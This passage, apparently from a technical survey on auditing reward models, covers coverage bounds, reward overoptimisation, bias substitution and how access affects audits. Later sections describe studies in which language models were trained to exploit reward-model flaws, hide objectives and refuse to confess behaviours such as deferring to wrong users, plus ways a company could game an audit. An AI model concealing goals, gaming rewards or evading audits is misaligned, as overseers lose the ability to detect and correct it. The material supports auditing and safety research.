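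Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example using 10 to 500 comparisons, with 100 repetitions at each size. The error in the weights, measured on the labelled pairs, fell as the theory predicts. The plain estimate still led to a bad policy, while the loss of the pessimistic policy fell to near zero.

### What coverage costs at the least

A better method than the pessimistic one could not do much better in the worst case. Let Λ be the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every method of choosing a policy from n comparisons, there is a problem on which it loses at least a constant times

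Λ × √(d/n)

This matches the guarantee for the pessimistic method up to constants. The problem consists of d/3 prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, response 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than response 2, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve response 1. The prompts share no features, so labels on one prompt don't help with another. Each prompt therefore has about 6n/(dΛ²) useful labels. With m useful labels, a method cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√m, and substituting 6n/(dΛ²) for m gives the bound.

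To keep the loss below ε, a developer therefore needs on the order of Λ²d/ε² comparisons. Doubling the coverage coefficient quadruples that number. The rewards in the construction are small, so the lower bound contains no γ and doesn't show how many extra comparisons large score gaps must require. The bound also applies to choosing a policy. Auditing a single policy can need fewer comparisons, because the auditor has to estimate only one direction in feature space.

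### Coverage without a list of features

The same idea works for any class of candidate reward functions. Each candidate has an error in the policy's value and a root-mean-square error, over the audit distribution, in the score gaps between paired responses. The policy's coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across the class. Multiplying this coefficient by a bound on the gap error gives a bound on the value error. For linear rewards, the coefficient is the square root in the penalty above.

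Many theorems use a cruder measure, the largest ratio of any response's probability under the policy to its probability under the data. Ren and Xie (2026) use it for simplicity in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and note that it can be relaxed by testing coverage only against the functions in the relevant class.

In the wool example, only 4.1% of the audit pairs contain response C, the advice to use bleach. A candidate reward that is wrong by 1 on C and right elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of √0.041, or 0.20, on the pairs. But training at β = 0.5 raises the probability of C by 0.53, so the candidate's estimate of that policy's value is off by 0.53. This error is 2.6 times the error on the pairs, and allowing errors on the other responses barely changes the ratio.

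| Policy | KL (nats) | Largest probability ratio | Coverage coefficient | Labels relative to β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| β = 1 | 0.27 | 10.8 | 0.53 | 9.6 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.97 | 54 | 2.62 | 231 |

If raters split almost evenly on every pair, an auditor would need about 7,400 labels to estimate the value of the β = 0.5 policy with a one-sided margin of 0.1. In fact, their choices are lopsided whenever C is in the pair, which makes those labels less informative and raises the number to about 22,700. Only about 920 of those labels concern C. The rest compare A with B, and the auditor needed far fewer for that comparison.

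All of these results assume that one candidate in the class is correct. If the only features were length and confidence, no choice of weights could express that bleach ruins wool, and the confidence set could be small without containing any candidate close to the correct one. A richer class reduces this risk, but it can raise and never lower the coverage coefficient, and it makes the reward harder to estimate.

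### One policy or every policy

Theorists distinguish between coverage of a single policy and coverage of all policies in a class. The second is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy in the class.

Someone who trains a policy with the pessimistic method can match a rival policy closely if the data cover that rival well. The method picks the policy with the highest pessimistic bound, so the chosen policy's bound is at least as high as the rival's. With high probability, the chosen policy's true value is at least its own bound. The rival's bound is below the rival's true value by at most twice the rival's penalty. The chosen policy is therefore worse than the rival by at most twice the rival's penalty, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

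An auditor has no such choice, because the developer has already picked the policy. If the developer simply maximised an estimated reward, the comparisons may well cover that policy badly, since badly covered responses are the most likely to have scores that are much too high. The auditor needs coverage of the deployed policy to certify it, and coverage of every policy that someone might train against the reward model to certify them all. In the wool example, the worst coefficient is 0.17 if β is always at least 2, but 2.62 if β can fall to 0.5.

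The number of features, d, also affects the two cases differently. For one policy fixed before the labels come in, a one-sided 95% limit uses 1.645 standard deviations whatever d is, provided that n is much larger than d. A confidence set that holds for all policies at once must contain the whole list of weights. In the large-sample approximation, this requires 2.2 times as many labels with two features and about 1,570 times as many with 4,096. An auditor who examines only one policy can therefore use far fewer labels by fixing that policy in advance.

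### Whole responses and single steps

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorists call the complete sequence a trajectory. Whole-trajectory coverage is the largest ratio, for any trajectory, of its probability under the audited policy to its probability under the data-collecting policy. Per-step coverage is the largest such ratio for the probability of reaching a given situation and taking a given action in it.

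Coverage can be far better per step than over whole sequences. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a process with one state and two actions. The data come from choosing actions at random, and the policy to be evaluated always makes the same choices. At each step, that policy is twice as likely as random choice to take its chosen action, so over 20 steps the ratio for the whole sequence is 2²⁰, about a million. Yet a moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate any policy in this process, because every step starts from the same state.

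Jia and colleagues prove that per-step coverage is sufficient even when raters compare only complete trajectories. Most earlier bounds for preference data, in a literature that includes Zhan and colleagues (2023) and Song and colleagues (2024), depended on coverage of the whole trajectory. The improvement can be exponential in the number of steps. A small total error is enough for this result because many trajectories pass through a commonly visited state, combining different beginnings with different endings. If the errors varied much on either side of that state, large positive errors early in a trajectory could not cancel large negative ones later in every combination, so the totals would vary too.

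The result is of little help with chatbots, as Jia and colleagues note. A language model's situation before each token is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. By the last token, the situation contains the whole response, so per-step coverage reduces to whole-trajectory coverage. The savings are larger in fields such as robotics, where different paths lead to the same position.

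Small changes per token can therefore compound. If a deployed policy makes each token at most 1% more likely than the data-collecting policy did, the ratio for a 500-token response can reach 145. At 5% per token, it can reach about 40 billion. A policy reaches these upper limits only if it shifts in the same direction at every token. An assumption about the form of the reward can also make the effective coefficient much smaller.

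Ren and Xie established the sharpest recent rates for data with labels on whole trajectories. Let H be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, C the per-step coverage of the best policy, and n the number of trajectories. With one numerical label per trajectory, their method's loss is at most of order H²√(C/n), ignoring logarithms. They also prove that every method can have a loss of order H²/√n, even when C is at most 2. Keeping the loss below ε thus takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, whereas the known lower bound when every step has its own label is H³/ε². Their lower bound covers only numerical labels. For preferences, they prove an upper bound with the same leading term, multiplied by factors that depend on the comparison model.

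Good per-step coverage is also not enough if reward is not a sum over steps. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, as when one false line invalidates a proof. Any method may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with C at most 2. By their formula, a 30-step task can take about 268 million trajectories before the average loss falls below 1/8.

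### Why staying close to the reference policy is not enough

Developers do not compute pessimistic bounds for large neural networks. Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not be directly usable on such networks and see the usual KL penalty as a substitute. An auditor might likewise be reassured by a small reported KL divergence.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that training a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, can fail even when the data cover the best response well. In their example, there are three possible responses with rewards between 0 and 1, and the initial model gives all three equally often. More than half of the data concern the best response, but a poor response appears in very few comparisons. If a rater happens to prefer the poor response, training raises its probability sharply. For any dataset of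 two or more comparisons, the trained policy loses more than 0.15 in reward with a probability of at least about 10%. This holds for Direct Preference Optimization and for two other methods that penalise distance from the initial model.

Huang and colleagues (2024) designed one of those two methods to prevent such failures. It adds a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the average squared probability ratio and so reacts much more strongly than KL when a rare response becomes common. The method still fails in the example when the penalty is weak. Rashidinejad and Tian explain that this doesn't contradict the guarantee Huang and colleagues proved, which assumes that the compared responses came from the initial model. Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses, in which case a policy can stay close to its starting point but be far from the data.

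Drawing the comparisons from the reference policy removes that problem, but one rare response can still become much more common without raising the KL divergence by much, as the advice to use bleach does in the wool example at β = 1. The auditor therefore has to check coverage on the responses themselves, which requires samples or probabilities from both policies.

### Rules of scaling

The main theorems above contain unspecified constants, so they describe how the number of labels scales but don't give an auditor an actual number. For example, with 4,096 features, LB = 1, 95% confidence and a coverage coefficient of 1, the bound by Zhu and colleagues gives about 10.6 million × C² comparisons for an error of 0.1, where C is the unspecified constant. That is 106,000 comparisons if C is 0.1 and 95 million if C is 3.

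The rules are still useful for comparing audits. Halving the coverage coefficient by choosing better pairs helps as much as quadrupling the budget. Jiang and Xie warn against reading only the dependence on ε and treating everything else as constant, because the "constants" may include a term that grows exponentially with sequence length.

An auditor can get actual counts by fitting the reward and using its standard errors, as in the quality-and-length example. To do this, the auditor needs many more labels than features and has to trust the Bradley-Terry formula. Some recent theorems have explicit constants, though these tend to be conservative. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves one for numerical ratings. It uses differences between ratings on the same prompt, so any shift common to the whole prompt cancels.

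Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions, scores and ratings lie between −1 and 1, and the ratings have a noise variance of 0.25. For a root-mean-square error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, after subtracting each prompt's average, the bound gives about 35,300 prompts with two rated responses each, or 22,900 prompts with ten. Using ten responses instead of two reduces the number of prompts by about a third but more than triples the number of ratings. The additional ratings reduce the noise within each prompt, but they provide no information about prompts that the auditor has not sampled.

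## The view that no fixed set of comparisons is enough

Coverage theorems help an auditor who knows which policy to certify. Anyone who later trains a language model against the same reward model will produce a different policy, and training will push it towards whatever responses the reward model scores too high. On this view, an auditor cannot certify that new policy from a score on a fixed audit distribution, however many comparisons the score is based on.

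### One rare response

Suppose the reference policy produces a bad response with probability 0.001. The other responses differ only slightly in quality, and the reward model ranks them correctly. But it scores the bad response, which should rank last, 10 points above the others.

If the auditor draws pairs from the reference policy, about 0.2% of them contain the bad response. The error lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.8%, a drop far too small to notice in an audit with a margin of two points.

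Optimisation at β = 1 multiplies the bad response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That raises the weight from 0.001 to 22.0, while the other responses together keep a weight of about 1. The optimal policy therefore produces the bad response with probability 22.0/23.0, or about 96%.

An audit of 1,500 pairs has a 95% chance of including this response at least once, but an audit of any size will probably miss a response that is rare enough. A thousand comparisons have only a 5% chance of including a response with a probability of 1 in 39,000, and at β = 1 that response gets more than half of the optimal policy's probability if its lead is at least 10.6 points. For a response with the same 5% chance of appearing in 10 million comparisons, the lead needed is 19.8 points, which is less than twice as large even though the audit has ten thousand times as many labels.

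How far this argument applies depends on how large the errors can be. If all scores lie within a range of 10 points and β = 1, no response rarer than about 1 in 22,000 can have more than half the probability under the optimal policy. About 33,000 random pairs would then have a 95% chance of including any given response that can. With a range of 20 points, the same chance requires about 730 million pairs. A fixed set can therefore be large enough in principle, but the size needed grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β.

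Real training also stops short of the exact optimum. It mostly reinforces responses that the policy has produced. A run that draws 100,000 responses has only a 0.1% chance of drawing one with a probability of 1 in 100 million, unless that probability rises first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on training time for a simplified policy that adjusts each response separately. The limit grows in inverse proportion to the starting probability of the response that training promotes. But a language model adjusts many responses at once, so a rare response can become common because it resembles others that scored well. Training runs also draw far more responses than anyone labels, since scoring them with the reward model takes little compute.

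### What rankings leave out

The agreement rate also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, although rescaling them changes the optimal policy just as changing β would. All four versions of the example below have the same agreement rate.

| Scores multiplied by | Lead of the bad response | Its share of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 52% |
| 1 | 10 | 96% |

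Lamparth and colleagues prove the general statement for every benchmark measure that uses only the order of the scores. They recommend that developers who edit a reward model report the root-mean-square score before and after the edit. An auditor can calculate this number from the scores, without any labels. However, this number does not always give the scale that matters in training, because some training software continually divides the scores by their current standard deviation, which changes the effective β during the run.

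If a reward model orders every possible pair of responses to a prompt correctly, optimising against it cannot lower the mean true reward at any β, whatever the scale of its scores. This is because optimisation multiplies each response's probability by a factor that never falls as true reward rises. But the result requires the model to order even responses that hardly ever occur correctly, and a sample cannot confirm that it does.

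### The same audit data with four outcomes

In the four situations Lamparth and colleagues construct, the same audit data precede both successful and harmful edits to a reward model. The responses have only three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, but the original reward model adds up all three features. The edit removes length from the sum.

In the audit data, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The edit raises accuracy on random audit pairs from 70% to 75%, so it looks like an improvement.

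The reference policy's features are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, but they can be correlated. In that case, the exact optimum has a simple form. Optimisation moves the mean of feature j by

(1/β) × the sum over all features k of (weight of k × covariance of j with k)

Removing length from the score therefore changes mean quality by −1/β times the covariance of length with quality, and mean confidence by −1/β times the covariance of length with confidence. Both covariances are taken under the reference policy, and the audit data contain no information about them. The table shows the four cases at β = 1.

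| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in mean confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves the language model when the reference policy's long responses tend to be poor, and makes it worse when they tend to be good. Neither more labels nor better raters would help, because the audit data are the same in all four cases.

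The name of the third outcome, bias substitution, is misleading because the formal definition counts any change in another unwanted feature. The term is supposed to mean that optimisation exploits a different unwanted feature instead, but in this example confidence falls along with length. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 would make confidence rise, and the rest of the proof would still work.

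The theorem also compares two reward models, whereas an auditor usually has one. In all four cases, optimising either the original or the edited reward model gives a policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy, so an auditor who asked only whether optimisation helps would get the same answer each time. But a small change makes the argument apply to a single reward model. Let the score be twice the length plus the quality. If length and quality are uncorrelated in the reference policy, optimisation at β = 1 raises true reward by 1. If their correlation is −0.8, it lowers true reward by 0.6. The reward model's accuracy on the audit pairs is about 65% either way.

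The construction cannot show how common such cases are, but Lamparth and colleagues offer evidence that unwanted features occur together in real language models. They examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that took the writer's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, there was no reliable link with length. Penalising or rewarding length could therefore change how often a model flatters people, but the size of the effect would depend on the kind of answer.

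### Sampling from the actual reference policy

The proof keeps the audit distribution fixed while the reference policy varies, much as a public benchmark uses the same pairs whichever language model a developer intends to train. An outside auditor may be able to do better by sampling from the company's reference policy.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this mismatch. An auditor who has samples from the reference policy and knows β can weight each response by exp(score/β) and divide by the total weight for its prompt. Weighted averages then estimate the true reward and the features of the optimal policy before anyone trains it. In the example with three features, these estimates would distinguish all four cases.

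The method works less well with rare responses. In the example with the bad response, an auditor who draws 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of getting no bad ones, in which case the weighted estimate of the bad response's share is zero. If the sample includes one, its weight of 22,000 raises the estimate to 96%, which is correct. The auditor would have to draw about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of getting at least one bad one, but would not need to have them all labeled. The scores show which few responses carry nearly all the weight, so raters can concentrate on those.

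Even so, this auditor can only describe policies that start from the sampled model, and needs new samples if the developer starts the next round from another one. The weights also assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the weighted estimate is unreliable if the optimal policy mostly gives responses that the reference policy seldom produces. They cite a 2025 proof by Fluri and colleagues that, under the same conditions, a reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a poor policy, even with a KL penalty.

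### Adding data from the optimised policies

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the auditor can distinguish the four outcomes with data from two more sources, the policy optimised against the original reward model and the policy optimised against the edited one. The auditor needs the true reward and a set of features for each policy's responses, with the unwanted features marked in advance.

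The proof is short because it follows almost directly from the definitions. An outcome depends on the change in mean true reward and the change in the mean of each unwanted feature, except the one the edit targets. Data from both policies contain those averages. The theorem therefore establishes what the auditor should measure, but not how many labels it takes to measure true reward well.

For finite samples, Lamparth and colleagues propose counting a change only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. They do not correct for the number of features, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. With ten independent features and 95% intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

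An auditor uses the list of features to detect side effects, and can detect only those that someone thought to include. An auditor who only wants to know whether true reward rose or fell doesn't need the list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and testing an edit with at least two reference policies of different origins.

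This theorem fits the view that a fixed set of comparisons is not enough. The extra data can only come from policies that already exist, so each new round of optimisation requires more data.

### Agreement rates and the results of training

A reward model with a high agreement rate can also make training slow. Razin and colleagues explain this through reward variance, which is the average squared difference between the score of a policy's response to a prompt and the mean score for that prompt. If likely responses all get nearly the same score, training receives only a weak signal. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise reward by a fixed amount, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the bound tenfold, all else being equal.

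High accuracy does not guarantee any minimum reward variance. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still score likely responses so similarly that training takes arbitrarily long. Another can order nearly every pair wrongly but raise true reward quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than the rest. Slow training wastes a developer's money, but it changes the language model very little. These results therefore give more reason to doubt that the agreement rate predicts improvement than to doubt that it protects against harm.

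Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five of the six on different mixtures of response pairs from the language model and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made the sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing how it ranked the responses. They also put all the scores on a common scale.

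| Share of prompts with the model's own pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Sixth model (true order, small gaps) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy, it was −0.28 on the model's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

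These correlations rest on six reward models. A 95% interval around the correlation of −0.51 runs from about −0.93 to 0.52, so the data don't show that accuracy is harmful. The sixth model, which Razin and colleagues built to separate accuracy from reward variance, also has a large influence on the correlations. Among the other five, accuracy on the language model's own responses gives exactly the same ranking as reward variance, while accuracy on UltraFeedback ranks the model with the highest variance last. One modest lesson for an auditor could be to take the pairs from the language model that the developer will train. Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship between accuracy and training results depends on which reward models one compares.

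Reward model accuracy became more useful as training continued. With an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less KL divergence.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models whose scores on the first RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No single reward model was best for every language model. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance throughout. The reward it assigned also rose the most during training, but true reward did not rise to match. Low accuracy and low variance can each lead to poor training results.

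Best-of-N selection is simpler, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the N responses, whatever the gaps between their scores. That may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-N results more reliably than full training. The correlation of 0.80 that Frick and colleagues found doesn't contradict these results either, because their language models learned from a fixed set of responses, while those of Razin and colleagues kept producing new ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite two further studies, by Shen and colleagues (2023) and Wen and colleagues (2025), in which audit scores failed to predict results even with the reference policy held fixed. The evidence as a whole supports using agreement rates to reject weak reward models, but it is too limited to show that a given rate guarantees a particular training result.

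### Corrections that moved the problem elsewhere

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether removing a bias can cause damage elsewhere in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a public reward model and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each condition with four random seeds. All runs lasted 600 steps and used GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

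| Measure | Start of range | End of range as penalty rose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and there was no statistically significant change in sycophancy. An auditor who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success.

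Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage, though it is less certain how. Lamparth and colleagues believe that optimisation shifted from length to confidence, since penalising length discourages hedging. Shorter responses may also have left out reasoning that helped the model recall facts. Both explanations fit their definition of bias substitution, which depends on what changed and not on why. The experiment used one language model and one reward model, so it cannot show how large the effect usually is.

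They also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled.

But best-of-N chooses between responses to the same prompt, so the correlation between reward and length within each prompt matters more. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter responses within each prompt, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, all five favoured longer responses after the correction. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell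 by 3.6 points in one case.

Part of this failure comes from a poor choice of statistic. An auditor with several responses to each prompt could have found the remaining correlation in a fixed dataset. But even a carefully measured correlation with length doesn't show whether the selected answers are right. The other correction, which Fein, Lamparth and others published in 2026, uses a linear probe of the reward model's internal features. It improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models.

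Finally, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and concluded that none had reported enough to certify success. In five, including the two corrections Lamparth and colleagues re-tested, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the trained or selected policy improved, but did not track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward under the resulting policy. This standard is strict because it requires evidence about side effects as well as overall quality. An auditor concerned only with policy value could give weight to the results of the 12 works, but would have no relevant measurements from the other 13.

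## The view that access matters more than the number of labels

Random comparisons will probably miss a very rare response that the reward model over-scores, but an auditor who has the model's weights can search for high-scoring text and read it. People who hold this view would use an audit's money and bargaining power to get the weights, training data and training records, and would accept fewer labels.

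### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues make this case for AI systems in general. An auditor who can see only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs matter, and tests built on these guesses have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

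For an average, though, independent draws and a fixed reward model are assumption enough. The argument has much more force for the worst case.

Having the weights helps because an auditor can then compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the score. Text is made of separate tokens, so gradients are harder to follow than with image pixels, but Casper and colleagues list several workarounds. Many of these produce unreadable strings.

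Such strings are hard to interpret in an audit of a reward model, since a language model may never produce them in training, whatever their score. Under the exact optimum, a response gets more than half of the probability roughly when its lead over the others exceeds

β × ln(1 / its probability under the reference policy)

With β = 0.1, a fluent response of 100 tokens needs a lead of 6.9 points to become common if the reference policy gives each token a probability of 1/2, while a nonsense string of the same length needs 69 points if each token has a probability of 1 in 1,000. An auditor who also has the reference policy's probabilities can therefore tell which of the responses they find could become common through training and which almost certainly couldn't. A group of similar responses needs a smaller lead than any one of its members, because their probabilities add up.

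Access also helps auditors who rely on labels. The penalty in a pessimistic bound depends on the reward model's internal features, which an auditor cannot work out from scores. And if documents show that the developers' raters were unrepresentative, the auditor knows which biases to test for first.

Cen and Alur argue that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence about the particular system being audited and the same test works on any kind of model. They leave open when an auditor needs more access.

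### Inferring a reward from a deployed model

An auditor can sometimes find out what training rewarded without seeing the reward model at all. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)) + β × ln Z(x)

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this result from Rafailov and colleagues to treat the difference between a model before and after training as a reward. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two responses to the same prompt. In the wool example, this is how the auditor recovered C's 2-point lead over B from the probabilities.

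The auditor needs the probability that each model gives to the same text. With access to token probabilities, the auditor can run the text through both models and add up the log probabilities of its tokens. Sampling responses and counting matches would not work, because two long responses are hardly ever identical. Without β, the auditor learns the gaps only up to a common scale, and could tell that C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A, but not that it is 2 points.

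Training also has to end near its optimum. If the company trained at β = 1 but stopped when the policy had only reached the optimum for β = 2, the auditor would infer gaps half their real size. Irregular errors are worse because they can change the order of the responses. If training also shifted each token's log probability by a random 0.05 for reasons unrelated to the reward, the error in the inferred reward for a 500-token response would be about 1.1 times β. The formula gives an answer for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other using a reward, so a plausible answer doesn't show that the conditions hold.

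The auditor recovers the reward used in training, but still needs labels or judgement to find out whether people agree with it. An auditor who also has the reward model's scores can use the method to check on the company without raters. The difference in score between two responses to the same prompt should be β times the difference in their log ratios. A poor fit means that training stopped far from the optimum, that it used other signals too, or that the company handed over a different reward model.

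### Inferring a reward from samples

Samples from both models can also reveal the reward, without any probabilities. Draw one response to a prompt from each model and shuffle the two. If the deployed model is the exact optimum, the chance that response a is the one it produced is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))/β))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the deployed model as the rater. It holds because the odds that a came from the deployed model and b from the reference model, rather than the reverse, are exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). In the wool example at β = 0.5, when the pair is B and C, C came from the deployed model 98% of the time.

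Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, fit a reward to pairs of this kind. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of text features and start with a bell-curve prior centered on zero for each weight. They use Bayes' rule, with the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood, to find which weights are plausible given the pairs. Because the exact answer is impractical to compute, they approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They split the pairs into five rounds, and the result of each round becomes the starting point for the next.

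They tested the method on language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, which wrote continuations of about 20 tokens. They had trained the "deployed" models themselves, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they could compare the inferred reward with the real one.

The uncertainty shrank with every round. Bou and colleagues measure it by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, here the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B it was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after the sequence of rounds. Spread over 2,048 weights, the width of that model's internal states, the drop amounts to a typical standard deviation only about 16% smaller. An exact Bayesian calculation would give the same answer whether the pairs arrived in one batch or five. More pairs will narrow the plausible range even if a weighted sum is the wrong form for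 the reward.

Retraining the original model with the inferred rewards gives better evidence. The reward from the first round led the model to write broken fragments that avoided toxic words, but rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward did. In a second test, on helpfulness, the inferred reward picked out the trained model's response in 72.9% of pairs, even with the 8-billion-parameter model.

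An auditor of a commercial model would face worse conditions. Companies often train in several stages with several reward signals, and the method would then return a blend of them. The auditor also wouldn't have the real reward to check the result against.

### Searches for hidden objectives

The most direct way to test how much access helps auditors is to hide a flaw and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

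Four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, because teams got both or neither. Some of the study's techniques need neither. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message, and in another, the model continues raw text with no chat formatting. Both can bring out things that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant, but they need an interface that public chat products normally don't provide.

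Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this kind of search on a much larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

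| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw-text completion, many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes varied prompts for the investigating agent. Tools that read or alter internal states raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the same tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

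These results are evidence against the idea that seeing inside a model is enough, at least with current tools and this agent. They are weaker evidence about access to training data, which the tools didn't include. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training.

Access can sometimes replace labels. Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. They measured success as the chance that a classifier ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no access to the models' hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. However, with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that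 were missing from the training data, and more training data usually made this worse.

### When the company can adapt to the audit

The formulas for sample size assume that nobody influences what the auditor sees. But the company whose reward model is being audited has an interest in the result, and may be able to influence what the auditor is shown.

The company being audited may choose which prompts the auditor gets. Suppose the auditor finds 70.5% agreement on those prompts, but they leave out a tenth of the company's traffic. Agreement on all traffic could then be anywhere from about 63% to 73%, depending on the missing tenth. More labels on the supplied prompts would not narrow that range.

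The company may know the test set. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can correct a model's outputs on known test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A reward model that had memorised the raters' choices would agree with them every time, which should raise suspicion, because even the true reward would sometimes disagree with them. A company trying to avoid detection would therefore leave in some errors.

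The company may also supply a model other than the one in use. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of this problem for classifiers that answer yes or no. The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers the auditor's queries honestly. Afterwards it may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to those queries, so repeating them would not reveal the switch. The auditor wants to measure the difference between two groups' rates of yes answers, which can range from −1 to 1.

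If the type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, the audited answers say nothing about the others. The largest difference in the gap between two models that both pass the check is then

2 − (share of group 1's inputs audited) − (share of group 2's inputs audited)

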